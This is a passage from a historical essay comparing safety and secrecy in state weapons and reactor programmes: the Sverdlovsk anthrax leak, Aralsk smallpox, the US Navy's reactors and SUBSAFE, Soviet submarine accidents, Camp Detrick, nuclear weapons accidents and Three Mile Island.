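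The usual explanation of the leak is a missing filter. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until he defected to the United States in 1992, made the story widely known. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours. Alibek's account is second-hand, because he belonged to the civilian half of the programme and did not work at Compound 19. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) also attributes the leak to maintenance staff not replacing a filter, based on accounts from people who had worked in the programme. The story is believable, but the institute has never released a logbook or inquiry that would confirm it. If it is true, one missing filter was enough to expose a city, much as one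 failed cooling system was enough to cause the Mayak accident.

The first victims fell ill on 4 April. On 11 April a laboratory identified anthrax, and the next day the authorities began sending suspected cases to a single hospital, No. 40. Medical teams disinfected homes, fire crews washed buildings and trees, and police shot stray dogs. Starting in mid-April, clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, about 80% of whom received at least one dose.

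Officials blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible, because anthrax had occurred among the region's livestock since before the revolution, and sheep and cows south of the city died of it that April. Newspapers and posters warned people against uninspected meat, and inspectors at road checkpoints seized and burned it. Soviet doctors later told American audiences that there had been 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and that all 64 deaths were from the intestinal form. They did not mention anyone who had inhaled the spores.

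The most careful independent count, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), lists 66 dead and 11 survivors. Other estimates vary widely, mainly because the KGB took the hospital records.

| Source of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Rumours that reached the CIA, October 1979 | 40 to 60 |
| US Air Force summary, about September 1980 | 200 to 2,000 |
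| Soviet doctors, 1988 | 64 |
| Meselson and colleagues, 1994 | 66 |
| Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002 | at least 85 |

The earliest rumours were closer to the truth than the estimates made a year later. The Soviet doctors gave a nearly correct death toll but a false cause, which probably made their account more convincing. More than 66 people may have died, since Meselson's team could only list those for whom some trace remained.

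### A line on the map

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, led a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Because the official records were gone, the team reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence. It had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. It also had gravestones from the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and some hospital lists. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who described the investigation in *Anthrax* (1999), directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their families. The interviewers wanted to know where each person had been in the days before falling ill.

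Meselson's team had home and workplace locations for 66 people and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Most of the victims were adults who spent the day at work, so a map of home addresses would have blurred the pattern. The team placed pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home, military reservists at their base, and everyone else at work. Of the 66 people, 57 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three had worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip, so the team moved them to their homes, bringing the total to 60. Moving them slightly favoured the team's hypothesis, but 57 out of 66 is nearly as convincing.

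The cases of five reservists helped to date the release. The men lived and worked far from the strip, but had attended classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8.30 am on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. So they must have breathed in the spores on or after that Monday, and the first victims fell ill on the Wednesday.

The team then checked the wind reports that the city's airport had made every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illness, the wind had blown along the strip only on that Monday, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of April, it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports. The team also found that livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres from the compound. The first documented livestock deaths were two sheep in the farthest village,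 on 5 April.

Bad meat could not plausibly have killed people and sheep along a straight line that matched the wind on a single day, though it could have made people ill in one canteen or neighbourhood. Autopsies also found chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that his team had "definitive proof", and he was right about the source of the outbreak.

The city was also lucky that the wind blew away from the centre. Dawn reports that many more people might have died if it had blown the other way. About 7,000 of the city's 1.2 million people lived in the zone most at risk. At a ceramics factory there, between 1% and 2% of the workers fell ill.

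The map could not show how much had escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, depending on how many spores it takes to infect a susceptible person. American intelligence analysts had estimated as much as ten kilograms, and William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The dispute mattered politically because a tiny release could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. But a factory can also leak that little, so even if Meselson's figure is right, it is weak evidence about what the institute was making.

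Russian pathologists had preserved tissue from the victims. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced DNA from two of them. Only about 1% of the DNA belonged to the bacterium, and the preserving fluid had damaged it, but they still covered 99% of the genome. They compared it with 193 other strains and found that it was a natural strain with no sign of genetic engineering.

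This result is consistent with both a leak and contaminated meat, since either could have involved a natural strain. It suggests that the ambitions of the early 1970s had not yet changed what the Sverdlovsk plant produced.

The Russian military has not accepted any of this. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in the Defence Ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said nobody on the base had fallen ill, but five people on the government's compensation list had lived in Compound 19. He also said foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax, which he thought ruled out a single military release. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture of strains in the two samples they tested, but earlier tests had not found one in those samples either, so this part of his objection remains open.

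### What the cover story cost

Concealment probably caused some of the deaths at Sverdlovsk. According to the dates Meselson and colleagues give for each victim, at least 21 of the 66 had died by the end of 11 April, the day the laboratory identified anthrax. For the week after the first patients fell ill, hospital doctors had to work out the cause themselves, though the institute's staff could have told them with a telephone call.

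Victims most commonly fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, and one did so after about six weeks. Antibiotics can protect people who have inhaled spores but are not yet ill, so a warning in the first two or three days would have reached most of the victims in time and might have saved dozens of them. After 11 April, medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to the patients' households, although anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. People who had been in the path of the spores, such as the patients' workmates, needed the drugs most, but a doctor who believed that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak had no reason to look for them.

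This judgement depends on when the institute's managers realised that spores had left the building, which nobody outside the institute knows. If the filter account is right, they would have found the missing filter within hours. They may have assumed that the amount was harmless, as Hanford's staff did with iodine, but they could still easily have told the city's chief doctor to watch for anthrax.

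The secrecy also held back medical knowledge. In 1979 Western specialists thought that inhaled anthrax caused illness within two to six days. The Sverdlovsk records showed that it could take much longer, but the KGB had them, and the figures came out only in 1994. Because deaths had continued for nearly two months, American analysts decided that a single leak could not explain the outbreak. They supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle, which was the Soviet explanation for all the cases.

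The American documents collected by Wampler and Blanton show that analysts moved slowly towards an answer. In October 1979, CIA analysts had heard rumours from a Soviet emigrant but thought the evidence insufficient. In early 1980 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published more details, and intelligence staff went back to their satellite pictures from the previous spring, which showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. By March the State Department was telling Moscow that it did not believe the meat story.

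The analysts correctly identified the source but got much else wrong. They reported that an explosion had caused the release and that the military had handled the response almost alone, keeping civilian doctors from the patients. Meselson's team found that soldiers had played little or no part in it. The people who knew most about anthrax seem to have left the response to doctors who knew much less.

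For years, respected Western scientists found the Soviet version more convincing. When the CIA asked Meselson to review its evidence in 1980, he noticed weaknesses, including its dependence on second-hand reports from doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. Intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of spreading a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge was discredited, partly by Meselson's work.

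Meselson met four Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986, and in April 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in three American cities. He called the Soviet explanation, that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. A CIA report written the month after the visit, subtitled "The Deception Continues", says the Soviet side explained the high number of male victims by claiming that the man of the house always got the biggest portion of meat.

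In his 1994 article, Meselson describes his earlier view more cautiously, as an impression that the Soviets had made a plausible case that needed more evidence. He deserves criticism for vouching for data he could not check. But he also kept asking to visit the city, published the findings that overturned his position, and brought in one of the Soviet doctors he had met in Moscow as a co-author. The intelligence analysts reached the right conclusion about Compound 19 more than a decade before he did, but they could not publish their evidence, and by then many scientists no longer took their word.

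### Smallpox at Aralsk

Eight years before Sverdlovsk, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the northern shore of the Aral Sea. Ten people caught it between August and October 1971, and three died. The Soviet Union had eliminated endemic smallpox in 1936, and its last imported outbreak had been in 1961. Local health workers isolated the patients, vaccinated the city and stopped the disease. The government broke its international agreements by not reporting the outbreak to the World Health Organization, which was in the middle of a campaign to eradicate smallpox and needed to know about every case. Outsiders learned of the outbreak in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation of the secret Soviet medical report.

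The first patient was a young woman who had been on a research ship in the Aral Sea. The Soviet investigators suggested that she caught smallpox when the ship called at a port, or that the disease came overland from Afghanistan, where it was still common. Bakyt Atshabar, the Kazakh scientist who provided the report, thinks a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye is the most likely source. He argues that doctors in the neighbouring republics would have noticed cases if the virus had come through there, and nobody reported any. This argument is weak, because nobody reported the Aralsk cases either.

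The strongest evidence for a weapons test is a statement by General Pyotr Burgasov, once a senior figure in the programme. In a 2001 newspaper interview, he said that the military had tested smallpox on the island and that a research boat had come within 15 kilometres of it, closer than it was allowed. He did not give the year, according to RFE/RL. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reports that he also said he had told Yuri Andropov, then the head of the KGB, about the infections.

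Burgasov's testimony went against his own side, which counts in its favour. But he was deputy health minister in 1979 and co-wrote the paper that blamed meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, so he had publicly given a false account of an outbreak before.

Rigdon and Fricker call the evidence for a weapons test circumstantial. Relias Media's *Is fear of airborne smallpox behind the federal government's desire for more* finds "elements of speculation" in the epidemiological analysis that Alan Zelicoff, an American physician, wrote to accompany the translated report. The cause was still more likely than not a weapons test, because a woman who had just sailed through the waters around a smallpox testing ground caught the disease with no other apparent source. But the evidence is much weaker than for Sverdlovsk, because nobody has been able to match her ship's position to the date of a test.

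When a government hides this much, people can blame it for deaths it may not have caused. Atshabar says that weapons tests were "almost certainly" behind the sudden deaths of hundreds of thousands of saiga antelope in 1984 and 1989, which officials attributed to a bacterial disease called pasteurellosis. The officials may well have been right, since pasteurellosis killed around 200,000 saiga in Kazakhstan within a few weeks in 2015, more than twenty years after the tests stopped.

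### A needle at Vector

In April 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Vector, Biopreparat's virology centre in Siberia, pricked himself with a syringe containing Marburg virus, which causes severe bleeding and has no proven cure. He died on 30 April. Tucker and Zilinskas, whose source was an anonymous weapons scientist, add that a colleague caught the same virus two or three years later and survived.

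Ustinov's accident is weaker evidence about secret programmes than the others are. Needle injuries happen in open laboratories too, and workers also died of infections at Camp Detrick, the centre of the American weapons programme. Ustinov ran a department and knew what was in the syringe, so the harm was not imposed on him as it was on the potters and reservists of Sverdlovsk. The main harm from secrecy in his case was to medicine. Doctors had seen very few Marburg patients anywhere, and a published account of his illness and treatment would have helped the next hospital to treat one.

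### Whose word to trust

According to Zilinskas, all the official documents on the Soviet biological weapons programme remain classified, and the military officers who ran it have spoken of it only to deny it. Nearly everything known from the inside comes from scientists at Biopreparat, the civilian half of the programme. Yet the worst accident happened at a military institute, and the smallpox test at Aralsk, if there was one, was also military.

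Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, is the most famous inside account. Its subtitle describes him as the man who ran the programme, although he was the second-ranking official of one part of it. He had good reasons to make his story dramatic, since he had defected to a country that wanted to hear it and later worked there as an expert on biological threats. He is less reliable on events before his own time. He writes that the first Soviet weapons research, in the late 1920s, concentrated on typhus, but Zilinskas thinks the historians who say it began with anthrax are more trustworthy.

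The main scholarly history, which Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas published in 2012, is more careful but is not based on state archives. They compared accounts from interviews, scientists' autobiographies and the work of Russian journalists. One researcher who looked for a secret 1967 Soviet decree on chemical and biological weapons found only an entry for it in an index to files that were still closed. Interviews gathered decades later also contain errors of detail. Zilinskas dates the Aralsk outbreak to 1972 and gives five deaths, but the Soviet medical report he had helped to publish dates it to 1971 and records three.

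The best evidence about Sverdlovsk comes from outside the programme. Researchers could locate and date the leak using gravestones, diaries and weather reports, which the authorities had not thought worth hiding. What happened to the filter and how much was released remain uncertain, because only insiders could settle those questions.

### Why nobody fixed it

Soviet leaders did hear about the accidents. If Burgasov is right, Andropov heard about Aralsk in 1971. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, said that he went to see Andropov about the anthrax. He said Andropov then telephoned Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, and ordered him to scrap the production plant. Although Yeltsin was the region's most powerful official, he could not find out what was happening in his own city. He believed the plant had been scrapped, and later learned that the military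 had moved the work to another region.

The programme had dealt with an accident in much the same way in 1937. Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the military institute outside Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine, travelled to the city and infected two other people. All three died. Health officials contained the outbreak quickly, and the government moved the institute to an island.

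After 1979 the production work moved to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan. This was safer in one respect, because far fewer people lived downwind. But the people running the programme still judged its safety themselves, in secret, and the programme kept growing and was largest between 1985 and 1988.

Nobody outside the programme could demand more information. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspectors, and a government that suspected a breach could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials could not disclose even part of the truth about Sverdlovsk, because explaining why so many anthrax spores were in the middle of a city would have revealed that the state was breaking the treaty. By contrast, Hanford's managers could tell the Atomic Energy Commission about their iodine releases in 1947 without admitting to a crime,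 and the British government could publish part of the truth about Windscale.

But the treaty breach cannot fully explain the secrecy, because officials hid the Aralsk outbreak in 1971, when the programme was still lawful. Tucker and Zilinskas point out that the Soviet government often kept epidemics quiet because they contradicted its image of a healthy socialist society. Breaking the treaty gave the government another reason to hide accidents.

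The programme shrank for political reasons that had little to do with safety. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the network was about ten times larger than Western governments had thought. Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to cut the programme back by secret decree, and journalists used the new press freedom to attack the official story that tainted meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In February 1992 Russian President Yeltsin told President Bush that a weapons accident had caused it. That April he banned the programme and promised better pensions to the victims' families. By 2001, Wampler and Blanton write, the families had apparently not received them.

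In 1988 the military shipped its leftover anthrax to Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea. It treated the anthrax with bleach and buried it in pits, though some of the spores survived. The island's isolation had been its main safeguard, but Soviet irrigation schemes were draining the sea. By the end of 2001 the island had joined the mainland, and local people were going there to look for scrap metal.

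## Have any secret state programmes been safe?

The best evidence that a state can run a dangerous military programme safely comes from the US Navy's nuclear reactors. They came out of the same arms race as Hanford. The government owns them, guards their designs closely and judges much of their safety itself, yet there is no credible account of a reactor accident on any Navy ship.

### The Navy's reactors

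In 1946 the Navy sent a group of officers, including Captain Hyman Rickover, to Oak Ridge to learn about reactors. Rickover was soon running naval propulsion for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and he stayed in charge until 1982. His first submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. By August 2025 his organisation, Naval Reactors, had operated 273 reactors for more than 7,700 reactor-years, according to DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program claims in its official overview (2025) that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release that harmed anyone's health.

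That record is long enough to be informative. If each reactor has a chance p of an accident in a year, the chance of seeing none in 7,700 reactor-years is about

$$e^{-7700\,p}$$

This drops below 5% once p is higher than about one in 2,600, so the true rate is probably lower than that.

The claim comes from the programme itself, but outsiders have had chances to contradict it. The ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, whose governments can test the water. The Environmental Protection Agency's surveys of American harbours agreed with the Navy's. In 1991 the GAO, which had spent years criticising the Energy Department's bomb plants, told Congress it had found no significant deficiencies at the naval laboratories.

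Naval discharges are tiny compared with Hanford's. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that in every year since 1971 the ships and their bases released under 0.002 curies (74 million becquerels) of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore. These figures leave out the first 16 years at sea, and the Navy did not ban dumping solid radioactive waste in the ocean until 1970. Waste is also easier to contain on a ship than it was at Hanford, because the by-products stay sealed in the reactor's fuel. The Navy's figures exclude waste from a separate government plant in Idaho, which for decades dissolved the Navy's used fuel to recover the uranium.

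Rickover believed that nobody was really responsible for something unless one person could be named when it went wrong. An executive order in 1982, which Congress later made law, kept responsibility with a single director after he retired. The director serves for eight years and answers for each reactor from research to disposal. A small headquarters makes the major technical decisions, and its engineers watch the contractors in shipyards and laboratories. Rickover interviewed officers himself, read copies of his staff's letters and rode on the first sea trials of most new nuclear submarines. The crews also live beside the reactor, so a careless decision endangers the Navy's own people first.

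The programme's director at the time told Congress that staff were expected to speak up when something seemed wrong (Bowman, 2003, *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*). Most organisations say this, so the programme's choice of technology is better evidence of caution. Rickover tried a liquid-metal-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*, decided that pressurised water suited ships better, and used water in everything that followed. The Soviet Navy kept experimenting with liquid metal, and in 1968 a reactor accident on one such submarine, K-27, killed nine of its crew.

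Giving one man so much authority had drawbacks. Congress repeatedly kept Rickover in office when the Navy wanted him gone. In 1985 the Navy Secretary censured him for taking gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built many of his submarines. Inspections also missed a cheating ring in the examinations for reactor instructors for at least seven years. The Navy expelled 34 sailors over it in 2014.

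Naval Reactors also shows that self-regulation does not always end badly. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, write that it kept authority over its contractors' workplace safety when Congress passed general safety rules in 1970. Its sites had 0.73 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, compared with 2.6 in general industry in 2024. Its Energy Department sites had no work-related deaths in 40 years. The comparison with general industry makes the programme look safer than it is, because the programme's figures cover laboratories and training sites but not the shipyards, where the work is more dangerous.

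The Navy's reactor programme is weaker evidence in favour of secrecy because it was far less secret than Mayak or Biopreparat. Its reactor designs are classified, but the Navy never hid the programme's existence and has published environmental reports since the 1960s.

### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test about 200 miles southeast of Maine, killing all 129 people on board. The court of inquiry thought a pipe had probably failed and sprayed seawater on electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the boat without the power to climb. 19FortyFive reports that some analysts doubt the flooding came first, because the Navy's underwater listening network did not detect it.

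Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003, in testimony published by SpaceRef, that the exact cause of the USS Thresher's loss is unknown but that its specifications had been deficient. During the submarine's last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found 14% of those tested substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard when the submarine went back to sea.

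The loss did not involve a reactor accident, so it leaves Rickover's record intact. But the standard procedure after a reactor shutdown was to cut off the steam, which protected the reactor but stopped the propeller. The crew could not restart the reactor quickly. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures to allow a faster restart.

The Navy set up a certification programme called SUBSAFE the same year. It covers every system exposed to seawater or needed to recover from flooding, and each boat has to pass at the design, material, fabrication and testing stages. According to NAVSEA, the command that runs it, records trace each piece of metal from its source and are kept for the life of the submarine.

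The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between the First World War and 1963, and has lost one since. *Scorpion* sank in 1968, and the cause is still unknown. It had no SUBSAFE certificate because the Navy had postponed the full work to keep more boats at sea. At the old rate of about one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost around 20 more submarines by now. But only three of the 16 losses came after 1945, so losses were already becoming rarer. At that lower rate, it would have lost about ten more.

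Callaghan (1987), in *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, argues that the submarine's loss increased Rickover's influence, because he used the hearings to persuade Congress that his management system should be adopted more widely. NASA also became interested. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied three organisations that manage high risks successfully, including Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE.

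### The Soviet submarines

The Soviet nuclear navy was also state-owned, military and in a race, and its safety record was very poor. Its worst nuclear accident happened on 10 August 1985 at Chazhma Bay, a naval yard near Vladivostok. Workers had just refuelled one of the submarine K-431's reactors, but the lid didn't sit properly and they had to lift it again with the control rods attached. Someone had misplaced the beam that was supposed to stop the lid from rising too far. The rods came out, the chain reaction went out of control and steam blew the reactor open.

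Ten men died in the explosion. *Chazhma Bay, Russia*, a page by campaigners against nuclear power and weapons, says that more than 290 people were exposed to radiation. Sarkisov and Vysotskii (2018), in *The Nuclear Accident Aboard a Nuclear Submarine in Chazhma Bay*, write that security kept the aftermath from most specialists and the public for over 30 years. That exaggerates a little, since Vysotskii himself had co-written a paper on the contamination in a Russian journal, *Radioecological consequences of a radiation accident in a nuclear-powered submarine* (Sivintsev, Vysotskii and Danilyan, 1994). Johnston, in *K-431 submarine reactor accident, 1985*, notes that some accounts confuse K-431 with K-314, another submarine that had a reactor accident.

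Counts of Soviet submarine accidents vary with the definition of an accident. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003) reports that the environmental group Bellona found at least 15 submarines with reactor accidents. The National Interest's *A Freak Atomic Accident Destroyed a Russian Nuclear Missile Submarine in 1985* counts ten, plus a runaway reaction during the refuelling of K-11. The K-11 accident happened in 1965, so the Soviet Navy had seen the danger of refuelling 20 years before the Chazhma Bay accident.

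Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two navies' reactor accident records. The Soviet Union built about 250 nuclear submarines, many with two reactors, so its reactor-years were probably of the same order as the American total. If the American reactors had been dangerous enough to have ten accidents on average over their history, the chance of having none would have been e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

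The Soviet Navy also had secrecy and state ownership, so they can't explain the American result. Race pressure affected the two programmes differently. The Soviet Navy was catching up, and it sent K-19, its first nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine, to sea in a hurry and without a backup cooling system. When the cooling failed in July 1961, crewmen went into the reactor compartment to improvise a replacement, and eight of them died of radiation within weeks. The Americans had the lead and could be more patient. The Soviet Union was also poorer, and its officers had little to gain by delaying a boat.

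American ownership alone does not explain the record either. In January 1961 a small Army reactor in Idaho, SL-1, exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod out too far by hand. The Army was under the same government and Atomic Energy Commission as Rickover, but it lacked his organisation, and SL-1's design let a single rod set off the reactor.

### Camp Detrick

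The secret American biological weapons programme began work at Camp Detrick in Maryland in April 1943. Its planners recognised the danger of infection from the beginning, according to the National Academies' *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011), but the precautions were not enough. *Pandora's Gamble* (2023), by the journalist Alison Young, reports that more than 145 workers had confirmed laboratory infections between 1943 and 1950. Nobody died in those years, but many of the infected spent days or weeks in hospital, and some were left with chronic infections or permanent disabilities.

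The programme ran until 1969 and recorded 456 infections and three deaths. Anthrax killed a microbiologist in 1951 and an electrician in 1958, and a virus from Bolivia killed an animal caretaker in 1964.

Arnold Wedum, a doctor who joined in 1946, directed safety at Detrick. His staff documented the infections, looked for their causes, and found that ordinary techniques with syringes, pipettes and centrifuges could throw invisible droplets into the air. A worker could breathe in the germs without having an accident to report. Detrick's engineers responded with enclosed safety cabinets and "hot suites", where air pressure is lower than outside so that air leaks inwards. The Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015) credits this work with setting the standards for laboratory safety.

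The methods reached other laboratories, but secrecy slowed their spread. The Army classified Wedum's account, *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953*, as secret until 1979. In the meantime he published general advice in a public health journal, and the safety conferences he helped to start in 1955 gradually opened to civilians. Vogel, in a dissertation on Detrick, writes that the equipment began as a way to contain secrets and became one of the programme's main legacies to open science. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) reports that laboratory infections have since fallen significantly at the Army's successor institute and elsewhere.

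Unlike those at Sverdlovsk, the people who ran Detrick's secret programme treated infections as data and fixed the causes. The programme's weakness was its treatment of outsiders. In September 1950 a Navy ship sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria off San Francisco to learn how a biological attack would spread. Within weeks eleven patients at one hospital had infections with *Serratia*, one of the bacteria in the spray, and one patient died. Nobody has proved that the test was the source, and a court rejected the family's claim. The city's residents had no say in the experiment and did not hear about it until 1976.

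### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The US military has never set off a nuclear explosion by accident. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* lists 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 and states that none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. In several, the conventional explosives around the nuclear material went off. According to Reese, who compiled the cases for a military medical course, only the bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968) spread nuclear material widely.

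According to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014), the official list of accidents grew from 17 in 1968 to 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980, and it still leaves out four failed missile launches at Johnston Island in 1962. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Most of these incidents must have been minor. Some of the official accidents were less dangerous than they sound. For example, the hydrogen bomb that fell from an aircraft near Albuquerque in 1957 was unarmed.

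The official count of 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion is consistent with both very safe weapons and quite dangerous ones. If each accident had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of none in 32 would still have been 0.95³², or about 19%. The individual cases are better evidence of how safe the weapons were.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of almost four megatons each. One came down by parachute and went through most of its arming steps. In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The memo became public in 2013 through the journalist Eric Schlosser. The switch worked as intended, but Jones knew that such switches could fail, and a short circuit as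 the aircraft broke up might have had the same effect as closing it.

In September 1980, at Damascus, Arkansas, a technician dropped a wrench socket into the silo of a Titan II missile. It fell about 70 feet and punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo intact. According to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), this accident led the Pentagon to prepare its list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents.

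By then Sandia's engineers had a remedy, which was to enclose the weapon's firing parts behind a barrier that keeps out stray current. They did this because a fire in an accident can melt insulation and send electricity down unintended paths. Current can pass the barrier only through a "strong link", a switch that lets it through after receiving one unusual pattern of signals. Inside the barrier are "weak links", essential components that fail at a lower temperature than the strong link does, so a fire should disable the weapon before the barrier gives way. The engineers aimed to keep the chance of a nuclear explosion below one in a million per accident.

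The armed forces were slow to fit these devices to old weapons because they worried that extra safety parts could stop bombs from working on command. Refitting also took weapons out of service and cost money that commanders preferred to spend on new ones. Sandia formally urged the government in 1974 to refit or retire the weapons it was worried about, and Robert Peurifoy, who led much of the effort, spent years pressing the case. In 1990, after the heads of the weapons laboratories raised concerns in Congress, the Defense Secretary took one type of nuclear missile off bombers on alert. A panel of physicists under Sidney Drell backed the engineers' concerns that December. Secrecy helped the military resist the changes because few outsiders knew about the dispute.

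### Two theories of accidents

Two social science theories explain this mixed record differently. One, high reliability theory, came from Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power stations in the 1980s. It predicts that a well-run organisation can operate a hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the theory's recommendations, including backup systems, letting the people closest to a problem act on it, a strong safety culture, constant training and learning from near-misses.

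The sociologist Charles Perrow took the opposing view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means one failure quickly leads to the next. He thought good managers could make these accidents rarer but couldn't rule them out. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Using formerly classified archives, he found a series of close calls behind an apparently excellent safety record.

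Sagan thought that backups could create danger, and that organisations learn badly because their members protect their own interests. *Limits of safety* adds that backup devices often share a hidden flaw and fail together. The Thule crash is a good example of a dangerous backup. The bomber was circling so that its crew could check whether the nearby early-warning radar still existed if the radar's communications failed. If its bombs had exploded, they could have destroyed the radar and made the accident look like a Soviet attack.

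The weapons cases mostly support Sagan. Sandia's engineers understood the hazard, but the military's interests delayed the fix for years. Naval Reactors fits high reliability theory better because of its training, continuity and open preference for hearing bad news. The fit is imperfect, though, because under the theory authority should go to the people nearest the problem, and Rickover kept the important technical decisions at headquarters.

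Perrow's defenders can say that Rickover avoided accidents by making his reactors less complex and less tightly coupled than the systems Perrow had in mind. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes its reactors as small and relatively uncomplicated, and able to cope with sudden changes without immediate action by the operators. This defence is reasonable, but it risks making Perrow's theory impossible to refute, since one can always call a system simple after it has proved safe. The theory also doesn't specify how soon an accident should happen, so another decade without one would not count against it.

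High reliability theory has a similar problem, because its founders chose organisations that were already known for doing well. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools for narrow definitions and for confusing reliability with safety. A nuclear weapon that detonates whenever its circuits receive the right voltage is reliable, but it is unsafe if a burning aircraft can supply that voltage. The *Thresher* had a milder form of this problem when its reactor shut down as designed and the submarine sank.

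## Did competing civilian developers handle similar hazards better?

Civilian nuclear power offers the fairest comparison with the weapons plants and the Navy's reactors, because it uses the same technology. Rickover's organisation built the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, around the pressurised-water reactor it had developed for submarines. Most of the world's power reactors are now of that type. American utilities, most of them private, then built their own stations under the scrutiny of a public regulator and the press.

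### Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American commercial nuclear power station began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. Instruments showed the valve as closed, and none showed how much water covered the core. The operators thought the system was getting too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

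World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* puts the release at about 370 petabecquerels (10 million curies) of radioactive gases. That is five times the radioactivity that left the Mayak site after the 1957 explosion, yet it did almost no harm. The gases were mostly xenon and krypton, which blow away without settling on grass or collecting in the body, and hardly any iodine escaped. Devanney's *The NRC at Three Mile Island* puts the release of the most harmful substances at less than a thousandth of Windscale's.

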